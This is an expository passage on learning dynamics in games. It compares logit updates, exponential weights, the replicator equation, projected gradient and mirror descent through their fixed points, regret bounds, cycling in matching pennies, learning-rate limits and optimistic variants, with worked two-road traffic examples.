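Hadikhanloo and colleagues state that any state that logit equilibria approach as ε goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. In *Regularized Bayesian Best Response Learning in Finite Games*, Mukherjee and Roy (2023) prove a similar result for populations whose members have different payoff functions. Their result also covers less common regularisers, such as the Tsallis and Burg entropies, if the regulariser satisfies one of two extra conditions.

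A logit equilibrium is also an exact Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game. Hadikhanloo and colleagues replace the payoffs F(x) with F(x) − ε∇h(x), which for entropy amounts to adding a cost of ε log x_i to each action. This cost rises as more players use the action, so a monotone game becomes strictly monotone and has only one logit equilibrium. A game with potential P remains a potential game, with potential P − εh. The continuous version of the logit update converges to the set of logit equilibria in potential games, and also in monotone games if payoffs are smooth.

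Other games may have several logit equilibria, and their number can depend on ε. For example, if a population chooses between two actions and each pays the share of people who choose it, the equilibrium condition is ε log(x/(1 − x)) = 2x − 1, where x is the share choosing the first action. An even split always satisfies this condition. If ε is below 1/2, there are two more solutions, in which most people choose the same action (99.3% of them when ε = 0.2). If ε is 1/2 or more, only the even split remains, although everyone choosing the same action is still a Nash equilibrium. A modeller who sets ε too high can therefore exclude the outcomes of interest.

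### Exponential weights

Exponential weights multiplies each action's current share by the exponential of its payoff:

x_{k+1,i} = x_{k,i} exp(ηF_i(x_k)) / Σ_j x_{k,j} exp(ηF_j(x_k)).

The learning rate η controls how strongly payoffs affect shares. Applying the formula repeatedly from equal shares shows that play is the softmax of accumulated payoffs:

x_{k+1} = Q(ηS_k), where S_k = F(x_1) + … + F(x_k).

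Other starting points only add a constant to each action's score. With other regularisers, this form of the rule is called dual averaging or follow-the-regularised-leader.

From an even split, one round of exponential weights gives the same result as the logit target with ε = 1/η, which may be why the two rules are often confused. They differ from the second round on. Suppose road A takes 1 and road B takes 1.5, whatever the traffic. With ε = 1, the logit target for A is 0.62 in every round, so 38% of drivers stay on the slower road. Exponential weights accumulates the payoff difference over rounds, so with η = 1 the share on A rises from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.82, and is above 0.99 after ten rounds.

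A state is a fixed point of exponential weights if the multiplication changes no share. This requires exp(ηF_i(x)) to equal the denominator for every action in use, so those actions must all have equal payoffs. Unused actions can have any payoff, because their shares remain zero. The fixed points therefore include all Nash equilibria, but also every state in which everyone uses the same action. The two-road game has three fixed points, x = 0, x = 2/3 and x = 1, and only x = 2/3 is a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has four, of which only the equal split is a Nash equilibrium.

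Play that starts with every action in use can't converge to one of the extra fixed points. Suppose it did, and some unused action there paid more than the actions in use. Near that state, the action would still have a few users and pay more than average, so its share would grow every round instead of shrinking to zero. The convergence proof in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026), which concerns a variant of the rule, first shows that the actions in use at the limit have equal payoffs, then rules out a profitable switch to an unused action. A modeller who checks only that payoffs have equalised hasn't ruled out such a switch. None of this guarantees that play converges.

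With η = 0.5 on the two roads, the share on A goes from 0.50 to 0.562, 0.600, 0.624 and 0.639, and approaches 2/3. If everyone starts on road B, nobody ever leaves, even though road A would cost nothing. This is similar to the drivers who only copy one another, since an empty road has no one to copy. If one driver in a thousand starts on A, the share passes one half on the ninth update. Near zero, the share grows by a factor of about e each round, so starting with a share a thousand times smaller delays this by about seven rounds.

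Rounding in a computer program can create this trap, because an action can never return once its very small share is rounded to zero. Storing the accumulated scores instead of the shares avoids the problem.

A small amount of forgetting also changes where the rule stops. In continuous time, exponential weights lets each score y_i grow at the rate F_i(x), with x the softmax of y. Abdelraouf and colleagues study a version in which scores also decay:

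dy_i/dt = F_i(x) − a y_i.

At rest, y_i = F_i(x)/a, so x is the softmax of F(x)/a, which is a logit equilibrium with noise level a. On the two roads, players who forget at rate a = 0.1 would stop at 0.647 instead of 0.667, no matter how carefully they compare payoffs. Forgetting also removes the extra fixed points.

### The replicator equation

When η is small, we can approximate exponential weights by a differential equation. The exponential exp(ηF_i) is 1 + ηF_i plus terms of order η². The denominator is then 1 + ηF̄, where F̄ = x·F(x) is the average payoff in the population, again up to terms of order η². Dividing gives

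x_{k+1,i} − x_{k,i} = η x_{k,i}(F_i(x_k) − F̄(x_k)) + terms of order η².

If each round takes η units of time, letting η go to zero yields the replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i(x) − F̄(x)).

An action's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation to describe evolution, where the payoff is the number of offspring and x_i is the share of the population with behaviour i.

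The scores lead to exactly the same equation. Differentiating log x_i = y_i − log Σ_j exp(y_j) gives (dx_i/dt)/x_i on the left and F_i(x) minus the average payoff on the right. Unused actions remain unused because of the factor x_i in the equation. Abbadi and colleagues show that the set of actions in use stays the same under any steep regulariser. With a quadratic regulariser, an action can disappear in finite time and come back later.

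On the two roads, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x), which is zero at the three fixed points found above. At an even split, the share on A grows at a rate of 0.125, which would take it to about 0.5625 after half a unit of time. One round of exponential weights with η = 0.5 takes it to 0.5622.

### Projected gradient

The projected gradient update takes a step in the direction in which the player's own payoff rises fastest, and then returns to the nearest allowed strategy:

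x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + ηv(x_k)).

Here Π is the projection onto the allowed strategies. In an atomic game, v lists the gradient of each player's payoff with respect to their own strategy, and each player projects separately. In a population game, v is the payoff vector F. A firm in Cournot competition needs to know only how its profit would change if it produced slightly more. Its strategy is a number from an interval, so projecting means replacing a value outside the interval with the nearest endpoint.

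To find the fixed points, we can use a standard property of projections onto convex sets. A point p is the projection of z exactly when (z − p)·(y − p) ≤ 0 for every allowed y. Setting z = x + ηv(x) and p = x gives

v(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every allowed y.

The step size cancels out, so it does not affect where the rule stops. In a population game, the inequality means that x is a best response to itself, so the fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

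Atomic games need one more condition. If player i's payoff is concave in their own strategy, it lies below its tangent, so for any alternative strategy y_i

u_i(y_i, x_{−i}) ≤ u_i(x) + v_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≤ u_i(x),

and no player can gain by deviating. Conversely, a player with a profitable direction at x would not be at equilibrium. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves the equivalence in this way for any positive step size. The result covers mixed strategies in all games with finitely many players and actions, because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities.

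Without concavity, the update can stop at poor choices. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) state the first-order condition for a strategy chosen from an interval. The gradient must be zero if the strategy is inside the interval, zero or negative if it is at the lower end, and zero or positive if it is at the upper end. Suppose a firm can produce any amount q from 0 to 2 and earns q² − q, because profit per unit rises with output. The amounts q = 0, q = 1/2 and q = 2 all meet the condition. Profit is highest at q = 2, where the firm earns 2, and lowest at q = 1/2, where it loses 1/4.

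Soleymani and colleagues call such states first-order Nash equilibria. In games without concave payoffs, they may be the most a modeller can expect. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) notes that these games may have no Nash equilibrium. Even first-order equilibria can be hard to learn. Soleymani and colleagues construct a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs whose first-order equilibria form a loop and one separate point. In this game, no continuous, deterministic rule that stops at every first-order equilibrium can also make the whole set a stable attractor from all starting points.

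### The three rules on two roads

With two actions, the projected gradient update changes the share on A by η/2 times A's payoff advantage. On the two roads, this change is η(2 − 3x)/2. The table compares the rules with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 in the logit update and η = 0.5 in the other two.

| Rule | Three updates from an even split | One update from x = 0 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.523, 0.541, 0.555 | 0.098 | 0.599 |
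| Exponential weights | 0.562, 0.600, 0.624 | 0 | 0, 0.667 and 1 |
| Projected gradient | 0.625, 0.656, 0.664 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

After two rounds, exponential weights is at 0.600 and still moving. The logit update slows and stops at almost the same value. A modeller who ends a simulation too early could easily mistake one for the other, so checking the fixed-point condition is safer than judging by how little play is changing.

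γ doesn't affect where the logit update stops, but it can affect whether the update gets there. With γ = 1 and the same ε, the share goes from 0.5 to 0.731, then 0.405, then 0.828, in growing swings around the logit equilibrium.

### Checking a published formula

Maheshwari and colleagues include a gradient-based rule among the targets for their common update, in addition to the best response and the equilibrium. An earlier version of the work, which Maheshwari and colleagues published in 2022, lists only the other two. For a population that faces costs c(x), the target of the gradient-based rule is

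f(x) = argmax over y of { y·c(x) − h(y) }.

This formula doesn't meet the paper's own requirement on fixed points. Its most visible problem is the sign, because c(x) contains costs and maximising y·c(x) therefore favours the slowest road. With entropy as h, the two-road game would stop at x = 0.196, where road A costs 0.39 and road B costs 1.80. The formula needs −c(x) instead of c(x).

With the sign corrected, the entropy version is the logit update with ε = 1. It stops at a logit equilibrium, where the share on road A is 0.571 in the two-road example. The paper correctly describes this version as a perturbed best response, but a perturbed best response generally doesn't stop at Nash equilibrium. A version with a quadratic regulariser doesn't stop there either. Its target is the projection of −c(x), with no reference to current play, and the share on road A stops at 0.6.

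The paper's theorems still hold because they assume convergence to Nash equilibrium, but they don't apply to drivers who follow the logit update. A modeller who wants to use the theorems could instead take Π(x − ηc(x)) as the target, since its fixed points are the Nash equilibria. This is true of exponential weights only as long as every road is in use.

In the version for atomic games, each player chooses a number x_i from an interval, and the target is

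f_i(x) = argmax over y of { z_i y − h(y) }, where z_i = x_i − η ∂c_i/∂x_i.

Here the sign is correct, because the player moves against the gradient of their cost. If h(y) = ½y², the target is the projection of z_i onto the interval, so this is projected gradient and stops at Nash equilibria when costs are convex. For other regularisers, a fixed point inside the interval must satisfy z_i = h′(x_i), or

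∂c_i/∂x_i = (x_i − h′(x_i))/η.

At a Nash equilibrium inside the interval, the left-hand side is zero, so the rule can stop there only if h′(x_i) = x_i. For this to hold wherever the equilibrium is, h(y) must be ½y² plus a constant.

Even with h(y) = y², the update can stop away from equilibrium. Consider Cournot competition between two firms whose marginal profit is 60 − 2q_i − q_j, so that each produces 20 at equilibrium. Under this regulariser the target is z_i/2, and each firm stops at 60η/(1 + 3η). This is 4.6 for η = 0.1 and 15 for η = 1, so long-run output depends on the learning rate when it should not.

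### The mirror-descent step

The cause of the problem is that z_i starts from x_i, while the regulariser pulls the choice toward its own minimum. These two effects cancel only for ½y². Mirror descent, an optimisation method that Nemirovsky and Yudin introduced in 1983 according to *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026), makes them cancel for any differentiable h. It starts from the gradient of h at current play and adds the payoff gradient to it:

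f_i(x) = argmax over y of { (h′(x_i) − η ∂c_i/∂x_i) y − h(y) }.

At a fixed point inside the interval, the derivative of the objective is zero at y = x_i:

h′(x_i) − η ∂c_i/∂x_i − h′(x_i) = 0.

The two h′ terms cancel, which leaves ∂c_i/∂x_i = 0, the condition for a Nash equilibrium when costs are convex. With h(y) = y², the two firms now stop at 20 for any η.

For h(y) = y log y − y, whose derivative is log y, each firm multiplies its output by the exponential of η times its marginal profit. With η = 0.01, two firms that start at 10 move to 13.5, 16.4 and 18.3 on their way to 20. But a firm that starts at zero stays there, even if its first unit would be profitable. Mirror descent has the correct fixed points at the ends of the interval only if the slope of h is finite there, because a strategy cannot move from an end where the slope is infinite.

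The same step works for probabilities, with ∇h in place of h′ and F(x) in place of minus the cost gradient. With entropy as the regulariser, the step adds ηF_i to log x_i and takes the softmax, which multiplies x_i by exp(ηF_i) and renormalises. This is exponential weights. With ½ Σ x_i², the step is projected gradient. The two rules differ only in the regulariser, and their fixed points differ only at the boundary, where entropy is steep.

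Anagnostides and colleagues note that for regularisers whose gradient is unbounded at the boundary, mirror descent is equivalent to responding to accumulated payoffs. With a quadratic regulariser the two rules are not equivalent and can differ greatly. Suppose that road A is faster than road B by 1 for ten days and then slower by 1, whatever the traffic, and that η = 0.5. Under both rules, all drivers are on A by the tenth day. Projected gradient lowers the share on A to 0.75 after one day of A being slower. If drivers instead project their accumulated payoffs, the share takes nine days to reach 0.75, because the new losses must first offset most of A's earlier advantage.

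## Whether exponential weights settles

Exponential weights stops only where all actions in use have the same payoff, but play may never reach such a point. In every game and against any opponents, a player who follows the rule with a suitable learning rate is guaranteed to earn almost as much as they would have earned with the best single action. However, players can earn this much while their strategies circle an equilibrium forever or move away from it.

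### The regret guarantee

Suppose that a player has n actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and learns after each round what every action would have paid. Let g_t be the list of payoffs in round t and x_t the player's mixed strategy. The player's regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = max_i Σ_t g_{t,i} − Σ_t x_t·g_t,

which is the total payoff of the best single action, chosen with hindsight, minus the player's own expected total. Under exponential weights with learning rate η and equal starting probabilities,

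Reg(T) ≤ ln(n)/η + ηT/8.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, W_t = Σ_i exp(ηS_{t,i}), where S_{t,i} is the total payoff of action i in the first t rounds. The sum starts at n and ends no smaller than its largest term, so

ln(W_T/W_0) ≥ η max_i S_{T,i} − ln n.

In round t, the player chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of W_{t−1}. The ratio W_t/W_{t−1} is therefore Σ_i x_{t,i} exp(ηg_{t,i}), the average of exp(ηg) under the player's strategy. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, the logarithm of this average is at most ηx_t·g_t + η²/8. Adding up over all rounds gives

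ln(W_T/W_0) ≤ η Σ_t x_t·g_t + η²T/8.

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives the bound. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) uses the same argument for players who only have estimates of their payoffs, but replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the cruder inequality e^{−z} ≤ 1 − z + z².

The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where it equals √(T ln(n)/2). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this learning rate is about 0.024 and the regret is at most 59 in total, or 0.006 per round. The bound holds however the payoffs are generated, even against opponents who know the rule and want to exploit it.

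Fictitious play has no such guarantee. Suppose that two actions pay 1/2 and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, and keep alternating. After the first round, fictitious play always chooses the action with the higher total so far, and that action pays nothing in the next round. Over 10,000 rounds the player earns at most 1/2, while playing either action every round would have earned about 5,000.

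In continuous time, the term ηT/8 disappears. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that total regret is then at most the difference between the regulariser's highest and lowest values, however long the game lasts. For entropy with a learning rate of 1, the bound is ln n for n actions, or 0.69 for two.

### What low regret implies about equilibrium

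In two-player zero-sum games, low regret brings the average strategies close to equilibrium. Suppose that the first player earns u(x, y) and the second earns 1 − u(x, y), which is zero-sum apart from a constant. Let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies, ū the first player's average payoff, and R a bound on both players' regret. Because u is linear in each player's strategy, low regret for the two players means that

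max_x u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + R/T and min_y u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − R/T.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

max_x u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y) ≤ 2R/T.

The left-hand side is the gap of the average strategies. With two actions each and 10,000 rounds, it is at most 0.012.

In other games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution π over action profiles such that no player expects to gain by committing to a fixed action before a profile is drawn from π. For every player i and action b,

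Σ_a π(a) u_i(a) ≥ Σ_a π(a) u_i(b, a_{−i}).

If the players use their strategies from one of the T rounds, picked at random, the most that a player could gain by committing to one action is exactly Reg(T)/T. The record of play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if every player's regret per round goes to zero.

This set contains every Nash equilibrium, but it can also contain very poor play. Suppose that two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each player also has a wasteful version of each action, which counts as the same choice but always earns 1/3 less. If both alternate in step between wasteful A and wasteful B, they earn 2/3 per round. Any fixed action would match only half the time and earn at most 1/2, so both players have negative regret, even though they would earn more in every round by switching to the ordinary version of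 the same action. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) discusses an example of this kind by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk.

Players who use exponential weights would not behave like this, because the ratio of their weight on wasteful A to their weight on ordinary A is multiplied by e^{−η/3} every round. We can't tell this from their low regret, so we need to study the rule itself to predict actual play.

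### Why play circles in matching pennies

In matching pennies, let p be the probability of heads for the first player, who wins if the sides match, and q the probability for the second. Heads pays the first player 4q − 2 more than tails, and pays the second player 2 − 4p more. In continuous time with a learning rate of 1, these differences are the rates at which the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) and ln(q/(1 − q)), change. It follows that

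- ln[p(1 − p)] changes at the rate (1 − 2p)(4q − 2), and
- ln[q(1 − q)] changes at the rate (1 − 2q)(2 − 4p).

The two rates add up to zero, so the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. It is 1/16 at equilibrium and zero when either player is certain to choose one side. Each value in between corresponds to a closed loop around the equilibrium. For example, if p starts at 0.8 and q at 0.5, p swings between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

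Mertikopoulos and colleagues find a conserved quantity like this for every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium x* in which both players use all their actions. It works for any regulariser h, with convex conjugate h* and accumulated payoffs y:

G(y) = Σ_i [h_i*(y_i) − y_i·x_i*].

Since the choice map is the gradient of h*, G changes at the rate Σ_i v_i(x)·(x_i − x_i*), where v_i(x) lists the payoffs of player i's actions. Each term is what player i earns minus what their equilibrium strategy would earn against the other player's current play. The two players' actual earnings sum to zero. An equilibrium strategy that makes the opponent indifferent between all actions earns the same amount whatever the opponent plays, and the two players' amounts also sum to zero, so G stays constant.

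With entropy as the regulariser, G equals, up to a constant, the total Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium, Σ_i Σ_a x*_{ia} ln(x*_{ia}/x_{ia}). This measure of distance becomes infinite when the probability of an action used in equilibrium falls to zero. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) derives a weighted version for zero-sum games that themselves evolve.

In larger games, orbits need not be closed loops, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. If no equilibrium uses all the actions, the actions that no equilibrium uses die out and play keeps moving among the rest. Among zero-sum games, they find that play can settle only in those with a single equilibrium, in pure strategies.

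### Why discrete steps push play outward

In discrete rounds, play leaves these loops. The quantity G, which is conserved in continuous time, is a strictly convex function of the first player's log-odds a and the second player's log-odds b, with gradient (p − 1/2, q − 1/2). One round changes (a, b) by 4η(q − 1/2, 1/2 − p), which is perpendicular to the gradient and therefore tangent to the loop. Because G is strictly convex, a step along the tangent always ends outside the loop, so G rises every round, however small η is.

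Near the equilibrium, p − 1/2 is about a/4 and q − 1/2 is about b/4. The update is then approximately a′ = a + ηb and b′ = b − ηa, so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) each round. With η = 0.1, a circuit around the equilibrium takes about 63 rounds and is 37% wider than the last. With η = 0.05, a circuit takes twice as many rounds and is 17% wider than the last.

Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, exponential-weights play moves out to the boundary, where players almost never choose some actions. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, show that the distance from equilibrium grows geometrically as long as play stays within a bounded region. Their result also covers some games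 with more than two players. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that players also tend toward the boundary when they respond to sampled actions.

The regret bound still holds, but with a constant η it guarantees only that regret per round eventually falls to about η/8, for payoffs between 0 and 1. A modeller who wants the averages to come closer to equilibrium needs a smaller η and more rounds.

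### Which equilibria attract nearby play

In games with finitely many players and actions, only strict equilibria attract all nearby play under exponential weights. Boone and Mertikopoulos trace this result through earlier work on evolution and learning.

A strict equilibrium attracts nearby play because each player's equilibrium action has a payoff at least some amount c higher than any other action's, and the gap is still at least c/2 when the other players are close to equilibrium. The odds of every other action relative to the equilibrium action then shrink by at least a factor of e^{−ηc/2} per round. This keeps play close to equilibrium, so the odds keep shrinking.

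A mixed equilibrium can't attract in this way because a player's payoffs from their own actions depend only on what the others do. Changing one player's log-odds leaves that player's payoff differences the same, so nothing directly corrects the deviation. In continuous time, a set of starting points therefore keeps its volume as it moves through the space of payoff differences, whereas a region around an attracting point would have to shrink to that point.

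*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) gives a method for identifying some of the starting points from which play is certain to reach a chosen pure equilibrium, provided η is small. The fraction of these points it finds drops rapidly as the number of actions grows.

In a population game, the payoff to an action depends on how many people in the same population use it, so a deviation can correct itself. For the continuous rule with a learning rate of 1, the KL divergence of play from an equilibrium x* changes at the rate

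(x − x*)·F(x).

In a monotone game the KL divergence never increases, and in a strictly monotone game it decreases everywhere except at x*. Play therefore converges to x* from any state in which every action has some users, even if x* is mixed. In rock-paper-scissors, the KL divergence falls if the gain from a win is larger than the loss from a defeat, stays constant if the two are equal, and rises if the gain is smaller.

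An example with two commuters and the same two roads shows the difference between the settings. Suppose that road A costs 2 if both use it and 0 if only one does, while road B costs 2 if both use it and 1 if only one does. If the other commuter chooses A with probability q, the expected cost is 2q on A and 2 − q on B, as in the population game. The game has two strict equilibria, in which the commuters use different roads, and one mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses A with probability 2/3.

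Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, study all games like this one, with two players, two actions each and the same payoffs for both players when their roles are swapped. They prove that current play always converges to a Nash equilibrium, apart from degenerate games and starting points, if the learning rate is suitable. For the two commuters, the outcome depends on where they start:

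- If they start with different probabilities, they end up on different roads, whatever the learning rate.
- If they start with identical probabilities, they remain identical and behave exactly like one population. They then converge to 2/3, provided that η is below 8/3.

With η = 0.5, a small difference between the two commuters' log-odds grows by about a third every round near the mixed equilibrium, while their average moves toward the equilibrium value. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a poor prediction for two commuters, though it is the right one for a large population.

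The result depends on the game's symmetry, so it doesn't cover matching pennies, which also has two players and two actions but whose payoffs change when the players swap roles. The proofs for the harder cases also require both players to have the same learning rate.

### Sets of actions that attract play

If a game has no strict equilibrium, a set of strategies may still attract play. Boone and Mertikopoulos consider sets formed by choosing some actions for each player. Such a set is closed under better replies if, whenever everyone plays within it, any player who switches to an action outside it gets a lower payoff. They prove that play that starts near the set stays close and converges to it exactly when the set has this property. The result also holds when players see only the payoff of the action they took. Play converges to the set at a geometric rate under exponential weights, and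 reaches it in finitely many rounds under projection-based rules.

For example, suppose matching pennies has a third action that always costs its user two coins. Heads and tails form a closed set, so players soon almost entirely stop using the third action. But they continue to circle or spiral between heads and tails, and the theorem doesn't describe how they move within the set.

The theorem is less useful in Shapley's three-action game. The six pairs in its best-response cycle are closed under better replies, but they use every action of both players, so any set formed by choosing actions for each player must include all nine pairs to contain them. Abbadi and colleagues extend the analysis to sets such as these six pairs. They prove that the pure action profiles in any stable set must be closed under better replies, but a closed set need not be stable. In one three-player game, play drifts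 away from a closed set even though no player can gain by leaving it from any of its pure profiles. Stability therefore depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as on how players rank the outcomes.

### Potential games and harmonic games

The two clearest cases, convergence and endless circling, correspond to two kinds of games. In a potential game, exponential weights in continuous time raises the potential P. For a population,

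dP/dt = Σ_i x_i F_i(x)(F_i(x) − F̄(x)),

where F̄ is the average payoff. The right-hand side is the variance of payoffs across the population, so P rises until all actions in use pay the same.

In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from all switches by single players add up to zero at every action profile. For example, if both players show heads in matching pennies, the first would lose 2 by switching and the second would gain 2. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, prove that under continuous exponential weights, every harmonic game has a conserved quantity, and play from almost every starting point returns close to that point infinitely often.

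Candogan and co-authors showed that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. The split is unique except for changes that don't affect any player's comparison of actions. Most games contain both parts, and the split alone doesn't determine whether play settles.

In discrete rounds, potential games also need a limit on the learning rate. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the potential never falls if all players use η ≤ 1/L, where L bounds how quickly payoffs change with play. The change in strategies between rounds then shrinks to zero. But play may not be close to equilibrium, since a large lead in cumulative payoff can keep players on an action that no longer has the highest payoff.

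### Learning rates that are too high

In the two-road population game, each round adds η(2 − 3x) to the log-odds of the share x on road A. If x differs from the equilibrium of 2/3 by a small amount e, the log-odds change by −3ηe. Near 2/3, the share changes by x(1 − x) = 2/9 of the change in log-odds, so the next deviation is approximately

e′ = (1 − 2η/3)e.

This shrinks only if η is below 3. Between 1.5 and 3, play overshoots the equilibrium in every round but comes closer each time.

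The potential gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on starting near equilibrium. If the share on road A changes by δ, P changes by (2 − 3x)δ − 3δ²/2. The share changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log-odds, so (2 − 3x)δ is at least 4δ²/η. P therefore rises in every round if η < 8/3, because 4/η then exceeds 3/2. Wang and colleagues' condition gives the same limit for two identical commuters.

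When η is above 3, small deviations grow. With η = 4, the share settles into a cycle, alternating between about 0.385 and 0.948. With η = 7, a share of 0.9999 goes to 0.901, then 0.062, then 0.99995. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous rule on an interval is chaotic if some value falls twice in a row and then rises to at least where it started. Such a rule has cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points whose paths never settle into any cycle. In 2017, Palaiopanos and co-authors reported limit cycles and chaos in congestion games with constant learning rates. Wang and colleagues cite further examples of chaos in zero-sum and other games.

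The average share on road A still converges to 2/3 in all these cases. The log-odds after T rounds equal their starting value plus η times the sum of 2 − 3x over all rounds. Since each overshoot is limited, the log-odds stay bounded, so the average of 2 − 3x goes to zero. But drivers do worse than at equilibrium. In the cycle with η = 4, the average cost per trip is 1.57, against 1.33 at equilibrium, because it rises more on crowded days than it falls on quiet ones.

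A learning rate of 3 means that a cost difference of 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the cheaper road by e³, or about 20, from one day to the next. Whether this is realistic depends on the units. If one unit of cost is 30 minutes, the limit of 3 per unit is 0.1 per minute, and at that rate a ten-minute difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The limit falls if delays respond more strongly to traffic. If the costs on both roads doubled at every level of traffic, the equilibrium share would stay the same, but the limit would fall to 1.5.

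### Shrinking the learning rate

Learning rates that shrink over time prevent overshooting in the two-road game. Once η_k is below 8/3, the potential rises in every round, and play reaches equilibrium as long as the rates sum to infinity. Shrinking rates also remove the need to know T in advance. A bound from Anagnostides and colleagues implies that, with rates proportional to 1/√t, regret grows no faster than √T.

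Decreasing the step size η_k over time doesn't make play settle in matching pennies. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + η_k²) in round k. With η_k = 1/k, the product of these factors approaches about 1.9, so players end up circling the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance, ever more slowly. With η_k = 1/√k, the product grows without bound and play keeps moving outward.

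Noise can also keep play from settling when learning rates stay constant. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) shows that in strongly monotone games, play may leave the neighbourhood of equilibrium infinitely often, but it always returns in finite time and, in the long run, spends most of its time near equilibrium. These properties can fail in other games.

### Counting the latest payoff twice

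Optimistic exponential weights uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. It adds them to the accumulated payoffs a second time before choosing:

x_{k+1} = Q(η(S_k + F(x_k))).

In the next round, the new payoffs replace the extra term, so the rule multiplies each action's weight by exp(η(2F_i(x_k) − F_i(x_{k−1}))), which depends on the trend in payoffs as well as their level.

In matching pennies, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Near the equilibrium, the distance eventually shrinks each round by the factor

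√((1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2), for η up to 1/2.

With η = 0.1, the distance halves about every 137 rounds, whereas under the ordinary rule it doubles every 139. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* shows that fully mixed equilibria in zero-sum games remain unstable if players' forecasts add half or less of the latest change in payoffs.

The paper also finds that when the players have different learning rates, convergence depends on the product of the rates. In zero-sum games with finitely many fixed points and payoffs between −1 and 1, play converges to equilibrium if the product is at most 1/6. One player can therefore learn quickly if the other learns slowly enough. If the rates are equal, η can be as high as 0.41. In matching pennies, the equilibrium attracts nearby play up to η = 0.58, so the general condition is somewhat conservative.

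Daskalakis and Panageas first proved convergence of current play for zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018). Orabona removed the uniqueness condition in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (June 2026). The proof covers all smooth games in which one player minimises a function and the other maximises it, provided the function is convex in the minimiser's strategy and concave in the maximiser's. The learning rate must be below 1/(3L), where L again limits how quickly payoffs change. The difficult step was showing that play can't stall near the boundary at a state that isn't an equilibrium, and Orabona found the argument with help from ChatGPT.

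Convergence can still be extremely slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traces this to equilibria in which some action has a very small probability δ. Play then spends many rounds near the boundary, where each optimistic step reduces the KL divergence only slightly. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows like e^{1/δ}. With constants set to one, that is about 7 rounds for δ = 1/2 and about 22,000 for δ = 1/10.

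Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no rate holds for all games, even with two actions per player. For any number of rounds, there is a game in which current play is still far from equilibrium at the end. In two-action games, at least one of the first T rounds has a gap of order 1/√T or less, up to logarithmic factors. But the strategies in that round can be far from equilibrium, so a small gap doesn't show that players have learned the equilibrium probabilities.

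The averages converge much faster. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports that optimistic exponential weights brings the average strategies in zero-sum games within order 1/T of equilibrium, and that each player's regret grows only as log T in general games. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, August 2026) gives a rule with a more elaborate forecast that keeps regret below a constant in every finite game. Outside special classes of games, low regret still leads only to coarse correlated equilibria.

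Optimism also works in harmonic games with more than two players. Lazarsfeld and colleagues (October 2026) prove that, under a mild condition on the game, current play converges to a Nash equilibrium at a geometric rate for entropy and several other regularisers. Wang and colleagues note that a comparable fix for games that are not zero-sum "remains elusive", and harmonic games are only a partial exception.

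These results assume that players know exactly what each action would earn against the others' current mixed strategies. Legacci and colleagues point out that, without this information, the optimistic rule also diverges in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Drivers who can look up accurate travel times for every road may nearly meet this assumption, but players who see only the outcome of their own last choice do not.

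## When the rules agree and when they reach different outcomes

In continuous-time matching pennies, best-response play converges to the equilibrium. Exponential weights circles forever, but its average play converges to the same equilibrium. A similar link between the two rules holds in every game whose payoffs are linear in the other players' play, and it limits where the rules can end up in the long run. If a game has several equilibria, the two rules can still reach different ones from the same starting point.

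### Average play and average payoff

Fictitious play responds to average play x̄_k, while exponential weights responds to accumulated payoffs S_k = F(x_1) + … + F(x_k). If payoffs are linear in the population shares, as on the two roads, the average payoff equals the payoff at the average state. Then S_k = kF(x̄_k), and

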